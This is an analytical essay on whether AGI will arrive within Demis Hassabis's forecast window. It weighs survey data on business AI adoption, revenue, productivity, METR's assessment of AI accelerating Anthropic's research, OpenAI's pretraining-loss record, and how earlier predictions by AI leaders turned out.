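The three-month contracts would be the most revealing test because they include the work that the index leaves out. The agent would have to ask what the client wanted, remember the answers, adapt when the client changed her mind, and find its own mistakes before she did. Nobody has yet published a large-scale test of this kind. A sample of 50 contracts at $10,000 each would cost $500,000 in fees, a small amount compared with what AI companies spend on training.

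## Evidence on integration from firms and the economy

Trials of real work can show that AI makes a worker faster, but not how much the economy relies on it. Measuring that requires data on how many people and firms use AI, how much work they hand to it, what they pay for it, and what happens to output and jobs. These four measures can diverge widely. For example, a café owner who asked a chatbot for a menu description last week and a bank that runs its customer service on AI each count as one business using AI, though the bank hands it far more work.

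### How many firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function. Under the new wording, the national share rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If the share kept rising at that pace, about 41% of firms would be using AI in October 2028, when Hassabis's window opens.

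The question changed again that month, when an executive order made the bureau ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise. The share of firms reporting AI use barely changed, moving to 24.2% and then 25.0%.

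Short dips in such data can mislead. In late 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that adoption had dropped sharply at firms with over 250 employees, and called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy". On the broader survey question, adoption at large firms then rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October. Anyone who lowered their odds of early AGI because of the dip would soon have had to raise them again.

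Surveys taken at about the same time also disagree. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared several and found adoption rates from 18% to 78%. Firm size explains only part of this gap, so most of it must come from differences in what the surveys ask and whom they ask. TechInformed attributes much of the gap to firm size, because the lower rate is based on firms and the higher one on workers. Firms with at least 250 employees are only 0.9% of American firms but provide 56.2% of jobs. However, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the bureau's own survey by employment, and the rate rose only from 18% to 32%.

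Respondents differ greatly between surveys. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, while Bank of America (2026) surveyed owners of small and mid-sized businesses. 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026) quotes results from Gallup, which surveys employees. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) gives figures for firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

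| What the survey counts | Period | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, any business function, last two weeks | Early October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| The same, firms with at least 250 employees | Average of six surveys to October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| The same, all firms weighted by employment | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
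| Firms in OECD countries | 2025 | 20.3% | Kommersant |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, according to executives | Published early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US employees, at work | May 2026 | 52% | 24 Chasa |
| Business owners, "in some capacity" | 2026 | 84% | Bank of America |

A forecaster using adoption as a marker should follow one row over time. Firms also predict their own adoption fairly well. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 20% to 23% of firms surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI six months later. From June to early November, 21% to 25% were using it, slightly more than expected.

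### How much work people hand over

Most users do little of their work with AI. More than two thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it regularly, but average use was 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled their speed in those hours, it would save them 1.5 hours, or about 4% of a 40-hour week.

Firms are similarly cautious. Of the American firms using AI around the turn of the year, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to take tasks over. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that just 6% of the small-business workers who use AI, or about 3% of all small-business workers, mainly automate workflows with minimal human involvement.

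The amount of work firms hand over to AI is a better marker of AGI than the number of users. Adoption will probably keep rising whether or not AGI is near, because even a modest tool is worth having if it is cheap. But few firms would let an AI run a process alone unless it rarely made serious mistakes. If the 6% rose to 40% by the end of 2027, that would be much stronger evidence for Hassabis's date than a rise in adoption from 25% to 40% of firms.

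### What customers pay

AI companies usually publicise annualised revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. Many outlets had reported $70 billion in September, but Axios later explained that this higher figure counted sales through partners in full.

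If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model and the cloud company keeps $30, OpenAI can report either $100 or $70 in revenue, and either may be defensible. But someone who compared September's $70 billion with November's $50 billion would wrongly conclude that revenue had fallen 29%. Anthropic counts partners' sales in full, so comparing its revenue with OpenAI's lower figure would make Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it is. Extrapolating AI revenue to forecast AGI requires figures calculated on the same basis.

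Adding up companies' sales can also count the same spending twice. If a programmer pays a start-up $20 for a coding assistant and the start-up pays $15 of that to Anthropic, the two companies report $35 in revenue, though the programmer spent only $20. When prices fall, revenue can instead understate growth in use. If the price of a token halves while customers use twice as many, revenue stays flat.

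Revenue is still a useful marker because customers are spending their own money. In late 2025, Mint put the industry's AI revenue at about $50 billion a year, against the $650 billion it would need to justify its investments. A year later, OpenAI alone is bringing in revenue at a rate of about $50 billion a year. Bank of America found that AI-related spending by small and mid-sized firms rose only 18% to 20% over the year to August, so they are not driving this growth.

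Even so, $50 billion is only about 0.16% of US output, and many of OpenAI's customers are abroad. If AI were already doing most economically valuable work, which is the standard for AGI in OpenAI's Charter, we would expect revenue in the trillions, unless competition had pushed prices close to the cost of computing. In that case, the gains should appear as much higher output.

### Output and jobs

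US productivity, meaning output per hour worked, grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). A single quarter is weak evidence of an AI boom because quarterly figures are noisy. Statisticians revised the second quarter's figure from 1.4% to 2.1%. For the year to the third quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives growth of 2.1%, slightly below the average of 2.2% since late 2019. That average is well above the 1.5% of 2007 to 2019, but AI can explain at most part of the improvement because the period since late 2019 began three years before ChatGPT came out.

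Executives report little effect from AI at their own firms. In the early 2026 version of *Firm Data on AI*, nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The October version covers nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries, who credited AI with adding only about 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth, according to 24 Chasa. An effect that small would not show up in the national figures, since the revision to a single quarter was more than three times as large.

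The executives in the earlier version expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. That period ends in early 2029, inside Hassabis's window. The executives doubt either that AGI will arrive by then or that it will change their firms quickly, and we can't tell which from the survey.

Few firms say AI has changed their headcount. In Census Bureau surveys compared by Tabarrok, 2.8% of firms in the winter of 2023–24 said AI had increased their employment over the past six months, and 2.6% said it had reduced it. Two years later the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%. But these overall figures may miss an early sign of change. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms that use AI in more functions, and invest more in changing their operations around it, are more likely to report job cuts. Individual workers' use of AI is not linked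 to job cuts once those factors are controlled for. If that pattern holds, job losses should grow as firms integrate AI more deeply, even if the number of firms using it levels off.

Total employment is a poor guide to AI's effects on work. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). With less immigration and more retirement, the country needs few new jobs to keep unemployment low. AI is also creating work. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that data centre construction reached a record annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the year before, and helped factories and builders to hire. AI could therefore be replacing office workers even while overall employment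 rises.

Workers' share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, as we would expect if machines were replacing labour. However, the share can also fall because companies raise prices faster than wages, so it would be useful evidence about AGI only if it fell quickly in the industries that use AI most.

### Where are the growth and the job losses?

A sceptic can accept that AI companies correctly predicted how fast the technology would improve and still ask why so little else has changed. Their record on the technology does not guarantee that they are right about its wider effects. AI's small economic effect becomes more surprising as the technology improves.

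In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think the effect is small because people and organisations change slowly. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on institutions than on what the models can do. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in April 2025 that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind invention.

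Jobs can also survive when AI becomes good at part of the work. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, AI is very good at spotting some diseases in images, but the United States has more radiologists than it did in 2016.

Radiologists read scans, but they also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. If reading takes 40% of their time and AI halves the reading time, each case takes 80% as long. Hospitals would then need as many radiologists as before if doctors ordered 25% more scans because scans had become quicker and cheaper, and more radiologists if doctors ordered 50% more.

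So the growth of the profession was not good evidence about how well AI could read a scan. Optimists about jobs also tend to overlook that cheaper scans created work for radiologists because AI could not do the rest of their job. An AI that met Hassabis's definition could do all the mental parts of the job, so more copies of the AI might meet the extra demand instead of more radiologists.

### Late effects and falling barriers

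One reply from defenders of short timelines is that general-purpose technologies, which change many industries, have shown up late in productivity statistics before. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity raised productivity in American factories only in the 1920s, about four decades after it became available. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old layout, and the gains came when they redesigned the factory.

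Accounting also helps explain the delay. Measured productivity follows a J-curve, dipping before it rises, because the statistics understate the gains at first and overstate them later. Suppose a hypothetical firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a day, and it assigns five of them to spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 95 units a day, so measured productivity drops by 5%, because the five employees' work is valuable but isn't counted as output. The next year, all 100 work in production and make 110 units a day with the new methods. Measured productivity rises by 16%, although the true improvement over the old methods is 10%.

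The J-curve is hard to refute, because weak productivity growth fits both a technology whose benefits are still to come and one that isn't much use. The current figures do not show a clear dip. Better evidence would come from firms that had finished reorganising. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms with broader AI use perform better commercially, but this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on AI.

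The other reply is that AI may remove the barriers to its own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but a capable AI could plan the reorganisation, connect old software to new and train the staff. A sufficiently capable one might need no reorganisation, because a company could give it an email account and a manager, as it would a new employee. On this view, AI's economic effect might stay small for years and then grow very fast once AI could do whole jobs.

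Kapoor and colleagues call the extreme form of this view technological determinism, and object that it assumes superintelligence would make every practical obstacle irrelevant. I think its effect would depend on the obstacle. AI could plausibly do most of the work of connecting systems and checking results that now slows firms down. It could not on its own change a licensing law or make a five-year drug trial finish sooner. Kapoor and colleagues do not treat these obstacles as fixed either. They ask, for example, whether simulations could replace some testing on patients.

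Kapoor wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon surpasses people. They agreed that until strong AGI exists, AI will behave mostly like a normal tool. They also expected it to saturate today's benchmarks by 2028 without automating the corresponding work. Small economic effects in 2026 would therefore match both sides' predictions and could not show which side is right.

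### Claims that weak effects can test

How much weak economic data counts against a forecast depends on what the forecast predicts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will have transformed the US economy by the end of 2028, at least doubling productivity growth, and a 30% chance that AGI will exist in some laboratory by then. Her marker is a clear jump in productivity growth by the end of 2027. For the AGI forecast, she gives this marker the same chances as in the earlier example.

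| Claim about the end of 2028 | Starting estimate | Chance of the jump if the claim is right | Chance if it is wrong | Estimate if there is no jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has transformed the economy | 10% | 80% | 17% | Under 3% |
| AGI exists in a laboratory | 30% | 30% | 20% | 27% |

If the jump does not occur, she should reduce her confidence in the economic claim by about three quarters, but her confidence in the technical claim by less than a tenth. Hassabis's October forecast is a technical claim, and today's statistics can show only how useful the predecessors of the AGI he forecasts are.

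Claims that AGI is already on sale are easier to test with adoption data. If GPT-6 Astra could outperform people at most paid work, firms would have a strong incentive to buy it. Low adoption in the three months since its release is little evidence against such a claim, because many firms would barely have finished testing it, but two years of low adoption would be hard to explain, even allowing for slow managers and cautious regulators.

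New firms would provide a quicker test than national averages. They have no old processes to redesign, so the usual reasons for slow adoption apply to them much less. If AI could do most office work, start-ups with a few employees should be winning business from established firms in lightly regulated fields such as advertising, translation and software within a year or two. An observer could track revenue per employee at firms founded since 2025, excluding those that sell AI. If that figure had hardly risen by the end of 2027, limits in the technology would be a likelier cause than slow reorganisation.

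## Evidence from AI companies on AI doing AI research

AGI could exist in a laboratory before any economic statistic changed. The laboratories' records might give earlier warning, especially records of how much AI speeds up AI research. Better models could help researchers build the next model sooner, and that model could help them even more. In the extreme form of this loop, which AI researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI develops its successors without people. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's effect on the speed of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability.

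Short timelines often depend on this loop. Suppose AGI needs six more years of progress at the pace of 2025. If AI doubles that pace once, AGI arrives in three years, at the end of Hassabis's window. If the pace starts at double and keeps doubling every year, AGI arrives in about 19 months. But the loop could also weaken if each discovery is harder to make than the last, and AI's help may then only keep progress from slowing down.

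### Why faster coding gives a smaller gain in research

Company statements on this subject tend to mix four quantities: the share of code that AI writes, how much AI speeds up coding, how much it speeds up research as a whole, and how fast models improve. AI could write 90% of a company's code without saving any time if engineers spent as long instructing it and checking its work as they used to spend writing code.

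Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: three to write the code, six for experiments to run on the company's chips, and one to decide what to try next. If AI makes coding four times as fast, the project takes 7.75 weeks, so research is 1.29 times as fast. Even instant coding would make research only 1.43 times as fast. Starting more projects at once wouldn't help if the chips were already busy.

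The effect on models is smaller still, because they also improve when companies train them with more computing power. If computing power accounts for half of the improvement and research for the other half, a fourfold gain in coding that makes research 1.29 times as fast makes models improve only 1.15 times as fast.

AI can loosen these limits by choosing better experiments or making them cheaper to run. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

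AI models made much smaller gains when METR gave them code that people had already optimised. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR let six models work on a recent record, with up to $10,000 per run. The best two were GPT-5.5, which improved the record by about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8, which improved it by about 1.5%. METR estimates, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so $10,000 of human effort would buy about 4%. Much of the 52-fold gain probably came from fixing inefficiencies that skilled engineers would already have removed from a real training run. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since METR's test.

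### Anthropic's surveys and METR's assessment

In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if this applied to all their work, today's AI would be as useful to Anthropic as having no AI but technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author considers that very unlikely, and would expect AGI much sooner if it were true. A fourfold speed-up of coding alone is easier to believe.

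By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated their speed-up at about 12x in informal Slack polls, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae reports that METR called the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual speed-ups are not the same as a company-wide speed-up. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

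Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

A better measure is how fast the models improve. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic and published its assessment on 5 November. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

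A twelvefold speed-up for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company. If AI made 55% of the development work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, development as a whole would go twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, development would be only 2.2 times as fast, so a much larger acceleration would require AI to speed up the rest as well. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

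METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with much uncertainty. If that estimate is right, Anthropic's models would have improved 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and AI raised this to 2 times. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had said in August that AI made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. The two statements are consistent if all the progress without AI came from research, since AI would then have made research 1.67 times as fast. If half of that progress came from more computing power, AI would have had to make research 2.3 times as fast to produce METR's total. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which also saw a private version of the August report, concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

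In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. METR's result is therefore less likely to be explained by wishful thinking.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months and, in a separate question, how much of its computing power. The median answers were 40% and 30%. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The researchers didn't have to make the trade, but deciding how much to give up probably encourages more thought than a Slack poll.

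OpenAI also reports large differences between kinds of work. Agents working alone succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. That is about $550,000 over a working year, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Heavy use also doesn't show how much AI speeds up research.

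In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute.

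However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the laboratory that Hassabis chairs, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, in The News International, reports his comments from an interview published on 29 November. He may have been referring to newer models, or may have meant that AI was useful at many stages without making the whole process much faster. The October statement deserves more weight for now because it refers to a measured trend. Google could clear up the difference by publishing its index with the latest models included.

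Hassabis gave his estimate of two to three years in the same month that his company reported no significant speed-up. He either expects AGI by 2029 at roughly the present pace or is counting on an acceleration that Google had not yet measured.

| Company and date | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | More than 80% | Share of merged code that Claude writes | Tom's Hardware |
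| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | About 12% | Share of code changes that need no person | Decrypt |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 4x | Staff's own estimate of their speed-up | Redwood Research |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 1.7x | Output per person, calculated from the headcount answer | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Less than 2x | Speed of research compared with no AI | Benzinga |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | 1.9x | Rate of model improvement compared with before October 2025 | The Indian Express |
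| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | No significant speed-up | Rate of the company's own AI progress | Decrypt |

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Loss measures how badly the model then predicts the next token in text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of OpenAI's own code.

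GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics when it started using a model that scored about 0.76. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and the model that scored 0.76 gave it 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, for METR) fits two straight lines to pretraining loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown instead.

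Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take about five to six months at the new rate, or roughly three years or more at the old one. If Pachocki is right about what such a model could do, the chance of AGI within Hassabis's window depends heavily on whether the recent pace continues.

### What else could explain the acceleration

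OpenAI attributes the faster fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. AI did contribute meaningfully to the design of the company's most recent models. So the record is good evidence that pretraining has improved faster in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the speedup.

Better data may be another cause. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. In their small training runs, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. OpenAI may also have trained recent models on more code, which would lower their loss on code without improving them as much elsewhere.

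The old rate was also unusually slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI's progress in that period came mainly from later stages of training. Some of the acceleration could reflect a return to pretraining.

Measurement problems might exaggerate the bend. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. The new tokens are longer on average and so harder to predict, which would have hidden some of the progress around 2024 and made the old rate look too slow. The tokenizer change would not explain the fast fall in 2026. The sample of code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured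 it.

Even if loss really were improving seven times as fast, AI's abilities would not necessarily be. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to OpenAI, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan published the company's own loss curve and argued that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

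| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points below o3. Loss can also understate progress, because some text is inherently unpredictable, which sets an unknown floor on loss. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, smaller drops in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence.

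The doubling METR reports at Anthropic is better evidence than the loss curve that AI is speeding up progress, but it too has other possible explanations. METR is confident that one of them, faster growth in training compute, did not occur. It also warns that non-AI causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

Progress has accelerated before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration around the time companies introduced reasoning models and relied more on reinforcement learning. A fourth measure, based on the coding test WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not emphasised. A new method can therefore speed up progress on the tasks it suits but not on others. An index dominated by those tasks would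 then appear to show general acceleration.

### Who can check the figures

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. It saw scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff surveys and internal documents, and it interviewed about 15 people. This access mattered because Anthropic's earlier estimate of the acceleration, which left out the newest unreleased models, was 1.7x rather than 1.9x. Outsiders who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped once, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

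The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this, arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. His concern is reasonable, but without that evidence the public has to trust METR's judgement. METR runs on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to models and free tokens. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

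Anthropic and OpenAI have also announced longer-term arrangements with outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The evaluators could produce a series of assessments rather than a single one, if their remit includes the speed of research and the companies do not remove the main figures.

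### What companies would need to publish

Sarma et al. and OpenAI both want regular measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research. Sarma et al. see a collective action problem, because a company that publishes these measurements when others don't may help its competitors and attract regulators. They suggest voluntary industry commitments or information-sharing through governments. OpenAI goes further and wants AI laboratories to be required to report such indicators publicly.

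A common format would matter as much as openness. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Microsoft's AI chief that laboratories' loss scores are not directly comparable. Kaplan adds that companies could manipulate loss if it became a limit, and he favours combining several measures. Publishing the following measures every quarter would let outsiders follow the trend.

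| What to publish | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Capability scores for all major models, including unreleased ones, with the date each finished training | The pace of progress, unaffected by when a company chooses to release a model |
| Loss per character on a shared, secret set of texts that an outside body keeps | A comparison between companies that does not depend on their tokenizers |
| Growth in computing power for training and for experiments | A way to separate the effect of hardware from that of research |
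| Share of research tasks that AI completes alone, by type and length | Evidence of whether AI is moving beyond assistance |
| Results of trials that give some research teams a new model before others, chosen at random | A measure of uplift that does not rely on staff estimates |

Companies could publish the most sensitive figures six months late and still leave time to judge a forecast for 2028 or 2029. They could also report growth rates instead of absolute amounts of computing power, so competitors would learn less.

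With such data, a forecaster could set a marker for the end of 2027: an outside evaluator finds that a leading company's models are improving at least four times as fast as in 2024 and 2025, mainly because of AI. Suppose she puts the chance of AGI by October 2029 at 30%, and thinks the marker is 50% likely to appear if AGI will arrive by then and 10% likely if it won't. Her estimate would rise to 68% if the marker appeared and fall to 19% if it did not. She could make neither update if the company removed the rate of improvement from the evaluator's report.

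## How earlier forecasts of AI progress turned out

Outsiders can't see most of the companies' data, but they can check past predictions by the people who can. AI company leaders have made several predictions with deadlines of about a year. The wording is often loose enough to be graded two ways, so the table gives a strict grade and a generous one.

| Prediction | Due | Strict grade | Generous grade |
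|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024: AI "smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | Missed | Partly right, if a few subjects are enough |
| Altman, January 2025: first AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Missed | Met in programming |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | June–September 2025 | Missed | Eight months late or more, and only at Anthropic |
| Altman, October 2025: "an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Unproven | Met on time |
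| Amodei, January 2026: AI doing "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work | July 2026–January 2027 | Heading for a miss | Arguable |

### Whose code did Amodei mean?

On 10 March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months" and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He expected programmers to still decide what to build and whether a design was secure. He did not say whose code he meant.

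If he meant all code, everywhere, he was badly wrong. In January 2026, months after the deadline, Fortune reported that AI wrote about 20% to 40% of the code at most businesses other than Anthropic. His prediction was closer if he meant only Anthropic's code, though still early. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to "many teams". Ryan Greenblatt's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (Redwood Research, 2025) estimated that AI's share of merged code across the company was nearer 50%. Including scripts that people run once and throw away would have brought the share closer to 90%.

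The share of code written by AI kept rising. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, said in January 2026 that he had written no code himself for over two months (Nolan, 2026). His account covers only one engineer, but Anthropic reported a company-wide figure of more than 80% in May 2026, 14 months after the prediction.

Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should reduce Amodei's credibility. He read Amodei's words as giving roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for the actual outcome. He thinks his own forecast would have given that outcome a little over twice that probability. This difference justifies a modest loss of credibility for one prediction. Greenblatt was more bothered that Amodei had called the prediction true.

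### Agents, interns and engineers

In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed, but the evidence is more mixed. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that general agents, such as one from OpenAI that could book a trip, struggled to attract users in 2025. Coding agents did much better, and by September Anthropic's was bringing in over $500 million a year. So the first agents had arguably joined the workforce, but few companies outside software could have pointed to a material change in output.

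Altman's next prediction did better. In October 2025 he called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

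OpenAI wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result, and Fortune (2026) accordingly attributed the success to the company's "own metrics". OpenAI's figures also show that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. That needn't count against the system, because human interns need help too. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, said he would pick GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* A fairer test would have given the same tasks to real interns and counted the interventions for both.

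The deadline for Amodei's second prediction is January 2027. At Davos in January 2026 he said, "I think… I don't know… we might be six to twelve months away" from a model that does "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from end to end. Sengupta's *Anthropic CEO's chilling prediction* quotes the hedges, but Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026) reports that he predicted "all" and omits "most". A model that does all of this work looks out of reach by the deadline. Google still needed a person for about 88% of its code changes in October, and Anthropic's staff say AI speeds up their work, which implies that they still do some of it. It is harder to rule out a model that does most of the work, because nobody has said how to measure "most".

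Only two of the five predictions, Musk's ("probably") and Amodei's first ("I think we'll be there"), claimed better than even odds, and both missed their dates. A leader who says "may", "might" or "plausible" can claim success if the prediction comes true without having to admit failure if it doesn't.

### Whose dates have slipped

One way to measure slippage is to divide the number of years a predicted date has moved back by the number of years between the two forecasts. A result of zero means the date did not change, one means the event is still as many years away as it was in the first forecast, and a negative result means the date moved earlier.

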